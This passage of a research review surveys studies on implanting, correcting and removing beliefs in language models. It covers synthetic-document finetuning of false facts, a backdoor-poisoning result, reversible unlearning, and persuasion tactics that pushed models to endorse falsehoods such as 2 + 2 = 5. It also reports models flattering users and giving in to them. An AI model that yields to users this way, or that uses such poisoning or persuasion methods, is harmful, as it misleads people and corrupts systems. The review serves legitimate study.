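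Paris and Berlin differ on four questions. One wrong answer can't change the choice, and Berlin can clearly beat Paris only if the model's answers match Berlin on at least three of the four. If they split evenly, as in the last row, the model's answers differ from those for Paris, Berlin and Rome on two questions each, so Rome can win even though nobody taught it to the model.

The direct questions compared the probabilities of the two capitals as endings to sentences about the country. The results are averages over five runs.

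| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital, control | Picks false capital, false training | Picks true capital, control | Picks true capital, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
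| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The false capital ranked above the true one in 95.8% to 100% of the direct comparisons, but training on it raised its share of choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Qwen3.5 almost always ranked the false capital higher in a sentence but still chose the true one in 96.1% of games. It had learned a new way to finish a sentence but still used the old fact, so its belief had not changed in the sense used here.

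The rules of the game explain part of the gap, because they hide small shifts. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time after training on the false capital, which is still far from 100% but higher than the 27% to 29% for control models. The lack of variety in the training text probably matters too. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, repeating one description was enough to change a model's direct answers, but the model used the claim elsewhere only after training on varied documents.

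Checking the model's direct answer can also miss damage. After training on a smaller set of 500 statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But its preference in those cases had almost disappeared, and they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

### What happens when the truth goes back in

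Further training on other material did not remove the false capitals. After 2,048 more training steps on text that did not mention the affected countries, one group of Qwen models began its answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. By contrast, the edits that Cheng and colleagues studied often faded under later training.

Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. In the experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But they picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. Control models that had never seen the false statements picked the right card in 88.4% of games after the same correction.

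The corrected models' wrong choices don't fit the explanation that the false belief survived its correction. These models picked the old false capital in only 25 of 825 games, while random choice would have picked it about 103 times. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was right and 49.0% of those where it was wrong, so their answers carried almost no information about what was true. When the true and false capitals were in the same group of four, a model that believed in either city should have given the same answer, but the corrected models got only 39.1% of these questions right, compared with 86.1% for the corrected controls.

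The better explanation is that the models had lost the ability to use the fact in this type of question, though they could still complete a sentence about a capital. For an owner, that may be worse than a stubborn belief, because a check of the facts would show that the correction had worked and miss the damage.

The damage was much milder when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones. In that case, correction raised preference for the true capital to 98.8%, while accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Across runs, these models sometimes did better than controls and sometimes worse. Completely replacing true statements with false ones may therefore do more lasting harm than presenting both.

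That conclusion is tentative. The severe result comes from three runs, in which the loss attributable to correction ranged from 27 to 72 points. That experiment also assigned each country the capital of the next in a cycle, which may have made the false capitals unusually confusing. When Tian and Rizoiu corrected Llama and Gemma models, even the controls became much worse at the game, so intensive training on a few facts can do this kind of damage without any falsehoods.

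### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from these posts, mixed into a much larger amount of neutral text. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model said police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text alone. Only 7 of the 15 included the false number, 183. Others included 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the 15.

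To test the number and the wording separately, the researchers wrote passages that paired 24 or 183 with "charged" or "arrested". When the passages paired "arrested" with the correct number, 24, the arson story still appeared in 58.3% of the model's answers. When they paired the correct word, "charged", with 183, the story never appeared, though the model repeated 183 in 41.7% of answers.

The number of replies that said 183 people were charged also fell during training, from 22 of 48 to 3, but the model did not become more accurate. When the researchers checked whether the number it gave was above 50 or 100, wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Models trained only on neutral text got 68 wrong, so the posts don't account for all of these errors. Corrected posts reduced the errors to 48, but even then no model ended up giving the right number.

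### What else changes

SDF can make a model bring up its new belief where it isn't relevant. One model, trained this way on a false account of how the American drug regulator approved Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when someone asked about a career in health policy. To reduce this, the standard procedure adds web pages and a marker, so that the model learns to bring up the subject when it sees the marker and mostly leaves it out otherwise. Asking the model whether it holds any surprising beliefs often reveals the implanted claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training also leaves detectable traces in the model's activations.

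Training on falsehoods may weaken a model's general distinction between true and false statements. In the probing experiment with Llama 3, the gap between the average scores of plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 in the original 8-billion-parameter model and fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after SDF. Training on two kinds of ordinary conversation left the original gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning lowered it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the only cause. Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF on single claims made a model worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones, while their own method mostly preserved this ability.

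General knowledge can also decline, though again the falsehoods may not be the cause. When Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5 on false capitals, its score on the MMLU exam fell by 4.4 percentage points. Training on the true capitals lowered the score almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The most worrying side effect appears when a model learns to state something that it still represents as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions when the training answers were mildly wrong, and to more than 60% when they were absurdly wrong. It also gave wrong answers to mathematics problems, but when offered a right and a wrong answer, it still gave the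 right one a higher probability.

The researchers then taught the model false versions of 12 news events in two ways. One set of training examples came from a model under instructions to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the event had happened, as SDF does. They used a probe to measure how much of the old belief remained:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) ÷ spread of scores on unrelated statements

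A high value means that the model still represents the original fact as truer than the new one. Both kinds of training made the model state the false version, but training on the coherent story led to less misalignment than training on instructed assertions for 11 of the 12 events. It also usually made the model represent the false version as true. Among models trained on instructed assertions, misalignment was higher when more of the original belief survived (correlation 0.96). This correlation is based on only a dozen facts, and one about Pluto caused more misalignment than the pattern predicts.

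Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found no screening method that could identify which training set would do more harm. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples for any false fact, since none of them looked dangerous. Owners who only want to update a model may have the same problem, because a true report that contradicts what the model learned earlier looks the same to the model as a false one. These results suggest that owners should give the model documents explaining what changed and what followed, instead of training it to repeat a new answer.

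## How earlier training resists later change

Synthetic documents had the least effect when a claim contradicted much of what the model had already learned. This suggests that the more text a model has trained on, the harder its beliefs are to change. The evidence is mixed, partly because "resistance" can mean different things. A model may learn a new fact slowly, which makes the change expensive. It may learn the fact quickly but return to its old answers during later training, or it may learn the fact but lose other knowledge. An owner can overcome slow learning with more training, but this may make the loss of other knowledge worse.

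### How facts enter a model

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo, a model whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon, and added them to OLMo's pretraining text. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. After every step, they measured the log-probability ℓ that the model gave to the right words in test sentences.

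Each time the model met a passage, the right words became more likely, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remained t steps after its peak was

R(t) = (ℓ after t steps − ℓ before learning) ÷ (ℓ at the peak − ℓ before learning)

After a model trained on a passage, the share of the resulting gain that it kept fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of further training. In a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in further training removed between 15% and 25% of the original gain. At that rate, the model would completely lose a memorised passage after about 100 billion more tokens. A model therefore retains a fact in the long term only if it keeps encountering the fact before the last gain disappears, which may be why models know common facts well and rare ones badly.

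Exact repetition produced larger gains than paraphrases but also faster forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar advantage for varied text in fine-tuning. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 learned 20 invented facts one after another. After the last fact, it correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 when each had been taught as a repeated statement, and 36.8% when each had been taught through varied examples.

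Chang and colleagues found almost no entrenchment. OLMo gained about as much from each passage after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining as after 170 billion, even when the researchers kept the learning rate (the size of the training steps) the same.

### Knowledge entropy

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reached a different conclusion with the same family of models. They treated each feed-forward module as a store of vectors v, which the module adds together in different proportions c for each token:

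output = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₘvₘ

To find out how widely a model draws on this store, they averaged the size of each c over many tokens and divided it by the total for the layer, which gives every vector a share p. The knowledge entropy of the layer is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the model's knowledge entropy is the sum over its layers. If a layer had four vectors and used them equally, H would be 1.39. If one vector had a share of 85% and the others 5% each, H would be 0.59.

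A gradient step changes each vector in proportion to its coefficient c, so when a model relies heavily on a few vectors, new facts mostly go into those, where they can overwrite old facts and one another. Kim and colleagues found that knowledge entropy fell steadily during pretraining, and predicted that models later in pretraining would learn less and forget more.

To test this, they took copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo from four points in its pretraining and trained each on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with 130 invented passages. In the table, "gained" is the relative improvement in the log-probability of the right words about the invented subjects, and "lost" is the relative fall in the average score on six general tests.

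| Pretraining steps so far | Gained, usual learning rate | Lost, usual learning rate | Gained, lower learning rate | Lost, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 25.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 2.4% |
| 369,000 | 24.8% | 12.9% | 23.0% | 3.2% |
| 554,000 | 21.4% | 17.0% | 23.7% | 4.6% |
| 738,000 | 18.8% | 19.5% | 22.6% | 7.3% |

At the usual learning rate, the copy with the most pretraining learned new material more slowly than the copy with the least, and lost more of its earlier abilities, as predicted. At a lower learning rate, it learned just as well but still lost three times as much. Longer pretraining therefore mainly increased forgetting, and it slowed new learning only at the higher rate.

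This also partly reconciles the two papers. Chang and colleagues measured the gain soon after each passage, while Kim and colleagues measured how much of it remained at the end of training, after later text had time to overwrite it. In the oldest copy, invented facts that had appeared only once ended up less probable than before training began.

It is less clear that falling entropy is the cause. Entropy correlates strongly with learning (0.94) and forgetting (−0.96), but so would anything else that changes steadily during pretraining, and in this model entropy fell by less than 1%. A better test was to amplify the least-used half of the vectors in the final model. The altered model learned more and forgot less than the original but did not match a mid-stage model with similar entropy, so the model's reliance on fewer vectors is probably only part of the explanation.

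### Too much pretraining

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found the same fragility in ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers compared copies of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The copy trained on 3 trillion was better before fine-tuning, but after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of that skill and about 2% lower on general tests. That put it roughly level with a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter version when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

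Their explanation comes from much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models predicted text. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the same amount of noise hurt it. The models had become more sensitive to any change in their weights. A conflict between old and new beliefs can't explain the damage, because random noise contains no new facts. Smaller training steps protect a fragile model but may keep it from learning the new task well.

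*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) traces part of this fragility to the standard practice of reducing the learning rate as pretraining goes on. This tends to leave the model at a point where small changes to its weights have large effects on its predictions. If that is right, a developer could make a model easier to revise by changing the training schedule, without teaching it any less.

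Long training can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn efficiently from new data. Most earlier studies of this loss used small networks or artificial tasks, but *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports it in language models with more than 100 million parameters trained on natural text. The loss appeared even when the mixture of text stayed the same. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, but the paper tentatively concludes that size can't prevent the loss. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show whether leading models lose plasticity before their training ends.

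### Facts that a model doesn't know

The evidence of slow learning is stronger for individual facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them. They asked each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and counted the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

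The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. By the time its accuracy on other questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since the model could already produce the known answers some of the time. After 50 passes it had learned all the training facts, but its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the peak to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly.

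Training on unfamiliar facts about where places are could also make the model worse at unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues think the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge didn't support. Consistent with this, when they replaced the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know", the accuracy of the answers it did give stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible cause, which is that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer also become more likely in unrelated contexts.

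Gekhman and colleagues chose to use real facts, so their experiment mostly tests information that is new to a model rather than information that contradicts what it knows. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) tests contradictions, but only in the smallest version of GPT-2. Training on 10, 100 and then 1,000 conflicting facts did progressively more damage to the model's other knowledge, while the conflicting facts became slightly easier to learn.

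### Do models spring back?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is unstable because it uses much less text than pretraining. They studied trained behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than facts, but their argument would apply to both.

It starts from the link between prediction and compression. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a model that predicts text better can also store it in less space. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to compress a huge dataset and a small one together, it saves more space by fitting the huge one well. Now add a little text of a third kind. Under certain assumptions about the data, Ji and colleagues prove that the model's fit to each of the original datasets worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

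size of pretraining data × loss of fit ≈ size of fine-tuning data × loss of fit

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this effect elasticity. They compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

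The theorem assumes the model compresses the pretraining and fine-tuning data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining, usually without the pretraining text, so the proof alone can't show that real models behave this way.

Ji and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and vice versa. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the loss was 0.167 from the third copy back to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. In some comparisons, the difference was below 0.001. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the two directions use different target texts, and the earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict.

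In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews became negative faster at first, and then the change slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. This shows that a small amount of text can undo a lot of fine-tuning. But the negative reviews taught the opposite behaviour directly, so a pull towards pretraining can't explain all of the speed.

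A model can return to its old answers and still keep a trace of the correction. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeated this kind of reversal and continued until the model's behaviour was back where it had started. The text from the first round of fine-tuning was still more probable than before. For film reviews, the average log-probability per token was −3.000 in a model that had never had that first round and −2.874 in one that had received 1,024 steps of it. Models with more training in the first round also relearned the behaviour faster.

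### Knowledge that comes back

Old knowledge can survive in the same way when an owner tries to remove it. In unlearning, the owner trains or edits a model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge, such as private information about a person. To check whether the knowledge is gone, researchers can train the model briefly on related text that doesn't contain the answers. If it then answers correctly again, the answers must have come from knowledge left in its weights. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) used this test on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from which researchers had tried to erase 18 concepts. With two existing erasure methods, accuracy recovered and levelled off within two passes through the text.

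Training on text about a different subject can also revive forgotten knowledge. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones revived more knowledge than sentences on the same topic. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, a few training steps on sentences with a similar structure brought the forgotten words back, while training on text about the topic restored nothing, however long it continued.

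Erasing other things can also partly restore an erased fact. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes erasing a fact about the Eiffel Tower from a small Qwen model, then erasing two unrelated concepts. The model's loss on the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when the fact was erased, then fell to 4.85 after the other edits. The probability of the right answer therefore dropped from about 95% to 1 in 7,400, then rose to 1 in 130. The relative recovery is large, but the model would still almost never give the right answer.

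Unlearned knowledge can return, probably because unlearning changes the weights very little. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks trained on logical clauses, in which researchers can tell which weights store each clause. Erasing a clause often left the weights close to their old values, and later training on unrelated clauses mostly moved them back along the same path.

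Longer fine-tuning may eventually erase more of what a network learned earlier. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) taught networks an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, then fine-tuned them on a version with some rules missing. The networks soon stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations changed much more slowly. In the meantime, they could relearn most of the missing rules faster than a new network could learn them. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer relearning took. The simplest rules were an exception, because a new network learned them almost at once, while a fine-tuned network first had to stop suppressing them.

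A model whose owner has tried to replace a false belief can therefore answer every direct question correctly while most of the old belief remains in its weights. This may have happened with the edits that faded under later training, after which the original answer sometimes returned.

### How much contrary text it takes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) measured how much false text is needed to overturn a fact. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, such as "ball" in place of "puck" for the object that hockey players hit. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on statements about these facts, written in many styles.

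When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to 55–64% when 90% or more were false. A quarter to a third of answers were usually unclear, so about 40% were correct when true and false statements were evenly split. The models' original pretraining gave the truth only a small advantage over an equal number of false statements.

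A model's preference often stayed the same for a long time and then switched within a few steps. With only false statements, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps of four passages each, or roughly 80 passages per fact. Sutradhar and Roger found that the benefit of extra text levelled off early. When they trained Qwen3 on 40 false claims, its belief rate was 0.08 with one document per claim, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. But they wanted a model that would accept any claim in the special tag, so these figures may not apply to overturning a single fact.

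Heavy training also damaged the model. Early in training, a model that had learned a false atomic number for helium could generate a supporting explanation, that helium has four protons. Later it still gave the false answer, but its explanations became fragmented and repetitive. Its scores on a test of common sense also fell sharply.

Churina and colleagues found that concrete, frequently mentioned facts shifted further than specialised ones, the opposite of what we would expect if repetition entrenches facts. They studied only 52 facts, so this may not hold in general. The result may also be due more to the false answers than to the facts, because common words such as "ball" are easy for a model to produce. Common words also survived better in the edits that Cheng and colleagues studied.

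Well-known facts seem harder to override than obscure ones when the contradiction comes in the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models first answered a question from memory and then saw a document that contradicted their answer. The document changed the answer in 84.6% of cases when the question was who directed an obscure film, but less often for facts as well known as the director of *The Dark Knight*. When models saw a document without answering first, they nearly always followed it, however well known the fact was.

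Research on attacks provides striking evidence against entrenchment. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models were no more resistant than the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

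Those documents planted backdoors, in which a particular trigger makes the model misbehave. The rest of the training text hardly ever mentions the trigger, so it doesn't contradict the backdoor, and the model has no earlier belief to give up. But the false answers that Churina and colleagues taught had to compete with true ones. Jose and Stastny similarly concluded that synthetic documents are better at adding an association than at overriding one. A few hundred documents can plausibly teach a very large model something new, but the backdoor result doesn't show that they could convince it that Paris is not the capital of France.

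### How far this resembles human stubbornness

Some of this looks like entrenchment in people. A model is less likely to adopt a claim that conflicts with much of what it has learned, and it can retain old knowledge after learning to give a new answer, much as people retain old intuitions after schooling. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) compares unlearning to experiments in which people repeatedly stop themselves from recalling a memory and later find it harder to retrieve.

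But people also protect beliefs for reasons that have no counterpart in training. Someone may reject a claim because accepting it would embarrass her or set her against her friends. A network has no reputation or group to protect, and it can't block a gradient step to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. It also doesn't reliably discount a bad source. Slocum and colleagues found that explicit warnings failed to stop models from learning most false claims.

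A network's resistance to changing a belief also depends on things that have little to do with that belief, such as the learning rate or how many facts share the same weights. One of the main drawbacks of changing a network's beliefs is that it can lose unrelated facts, and long pretraining seems to make this worse. A person who finally gives up a belief about vaccines doesn't usually forget who founded a company.

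## Experiments that argue with a model in conversation

An argument can change what a model says without changing its weights. This in-context change can't damage the model's other knowledge, but it normally ends with the conversation. Some chatbots now have a memory feature that carries material from earlier conversations into later ones, so a change can last longer, but only for that user.

This makes argument a poor way for an owner to correct a model permanently, but it does let researchers compare models directly with people.

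### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

In Quine's web of belief, people give up their most central beliefs last. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models do the same. They chose five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models began by rejecting them. The researchers then argued with each model for up to 20 turns, without offering any evidence for the false statement. They used four kinds of pressure:

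- Epistemic: the model only repeats its training text and has no way to check it, so it can't know that its answer is true.
- Relational: the model and the user are friends or partners, and partners should trust each other.
- Concession exploitation: the model has already admitted that it lacks certainty, so it must apply this admission to the statement in question.
- Meta-argumentative: the user describes the model's habits in argument, for example that it always finds "a graceful way to stop talking" when it would have to commit itself.

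The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it merely admitted some uncertainty.

All eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, gave in, typically within three to eight turns. Appealing to their relationship with the user was enough to make each of them give in. For example, some Gemini and DeepSeek models agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user said they were friends and friends trust each other.

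Some of the eight successor models from February 2026, a group that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were much harder to move. They rejected appeals to friendship and pointed out contradictions in the user's argument, even when the user threatened to end the conversation. Questioning the basis of their knowledge worked better. They first conceded that their confidence came only from training, then accepted that this applied to particular facts, and finally withdrew the disputed claim. The most resistant models gave way only after the user described their own argumentative tactics to them.

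This is the wrong way round according to the principle of minimal change. Someone who can't reconcile "2 + 2 = 4" with something she conceded a few minutes ago should take back the concession. She could also admit that she can't answer the argument and keep her belief anyway, as most people would if a philosopher asked them to prove that they weren't dreaming.

But the study can't show how often models give way. The researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded whether the model gave way in any of them, so a model that did so once looks the same as one that did so every time. A model also has 100 chances to give way over five runs of 20 turns. If it had a 2% chance of doing so at each turn, and the turns were independent, it would give way at least once 87% of the time. Turns in a real conversation aren't independent, but the example shows how a rare failure can look like a common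 one. The researchers also refined their arguments until they worked.

Sokol and colleagues did not try the same script on people. After 20 turns on scepticism, a person might also agree that nobody really knows anything, if only to end the conversation, and still believe that the Earth is round. It is also unclear whether the models' beliefs changed. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon, but it may just have been playing along.

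### Rates of surrender, and training against it

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) measured how often persuasion changes models' answers. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether online posts were hateful. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer by repetition, logic, credibility or emotion, and each model received up to four of them. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again in a separate prompt and took the answer from the model's probabilities. They did this because a model may reject an argument in words and still change its answer.

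The smallest model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, held out against all four messages in only 3.5% of cases, and 82.5% of its changes came after the first message. GPT-4o-mini held out most often, in 71.7% of cases. Larger models did not always hold out more often than smaller ones. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 held out in 49.3% of cases, compared with 32.5% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Models held out least often on medical questions, in an average of 18.0% of cases.

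Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude become more resistant to persuasion. The researchers tried something similar by asking the models to state their confidence with each answer. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject, this made the model easier to persuade.

They then tried to make the models more resistant. For each model, they collected cases in which a message had made it abandon a right answer, fine-tuned it on 400 of them to recognise the tactic and keep its answer, and tested it on 100 others. They also tried prompting each model to maintain correct answers when someone argues against them. The table gives the share of cases in which each model kept its right answer.

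| Model | No help | Instruction in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Fine-tuning did almost nothing for three of the models, and the instruction, which requires no training, worked nearly as well or better in every case. The training method may partly explain the difference between models, because Huang, Kwak and An trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a version of LoRA.

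Every message in this test argued for the wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would score 100%. The test therefore can't distinguish such a model from the kind owners want, which resists bad arguments and accepts good ones.

### Stubborn and too easily shaken

Chatbots sometimes defend a wrong answer with great confidence and sometimes abandon a right one at the first objection. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these tendencies using an experiment that would be impossible with people.

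Researchers asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. Then they showed it advice they had made up and attributed to a second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no opinion. In half of the trials, the model could see its first answer in the conversation. In the other half, the researchers hid that answer by replacing it with "xx", which would not have worked on a person, who would remember her answer.

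Most of the results come from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer an average of 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Showing the first answer gave the model no new information about the city, but it raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points.

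Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias in people, who tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it. In Gemma, the effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect either, because when the researchers replaced the model's right answer with a wrong one on a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, the model corrected it 74.5% of the time.

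The excess doubt appears when we compare the model with Bayes' rule. In this task, the rule that Rui used becomes

odds after = odds before × (1 − a) ÷ a

where a is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and the adviser is right 70% of the time. The odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 1.7, so the model should still be 63% sure and keep its answer. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as the rule allows. In this example, that would leave it only 37% sure, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, the model's confidence rose by about the right amount.

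When there are two options, a rational believer should switch to the adviser's answer only if her confidence in her own is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
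|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Disagreement from an adviser that was right half the time, no better than a coin flip, was enough to change most answers in which the model had less than 77% confidence.

In an ordinary chat, the model can see its earlier answers, so both biases apply and partly cancel out. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was visible, Gemma ended up about 9 points too confident, compared with 30 points too doubtful when that answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues also found the bias towards a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

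A common explanation for models giving way is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. The people whose ratings guide fine-tuning tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy probably contributes, but if it were the only cause, a model should overreact to agreement as well as to disagreement, and it should not favor its own first answer. A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), argues that the confidence a model reports depends more on its commitment to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

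People are also harder to persuade when they are more confident. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered questions and then discussed them with a human or an AI that disagreed. The odds that they would change their minds fell by about a fifth for each additional 10 percentage points of initial confidence.

### Deference to experts

The supposed source of an answer also affects how models respond. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." They attributed the same answers to experts, friends or other language models, and made those answers correct half the time.

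On reading-comprehension questions, the models got about 11% wrong without any advice. They gave the wrong answer 16.0% of the time when nine other language models had supposedly given it, and 36.5% of the time when nine experts had. Friends had about as much influence as language models. On moral questions, which have less definite answers, the models followed wrong experts 63.9% of the time.

The researchers also had one person and one language model give opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed their answers here, but when they did on the reading questions, they sided with a human expert 91.2% of the time and with a friend 39.8%.

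It is reasonable to trust experts, and the models had no information showing that these ones were guessing. Oddly, a claim's source affects models a lot in conversation but, as Slocum and colleagues found, very little in training. Argument therefore has one advantage over retraining, because the model can take the source into account, but it also gives some undeserved influence to anyone who types the word "expert".

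### Yielding to a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on social pressure in humans. He asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People followed the actors about 32% of the time. The rate fell to about 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer.

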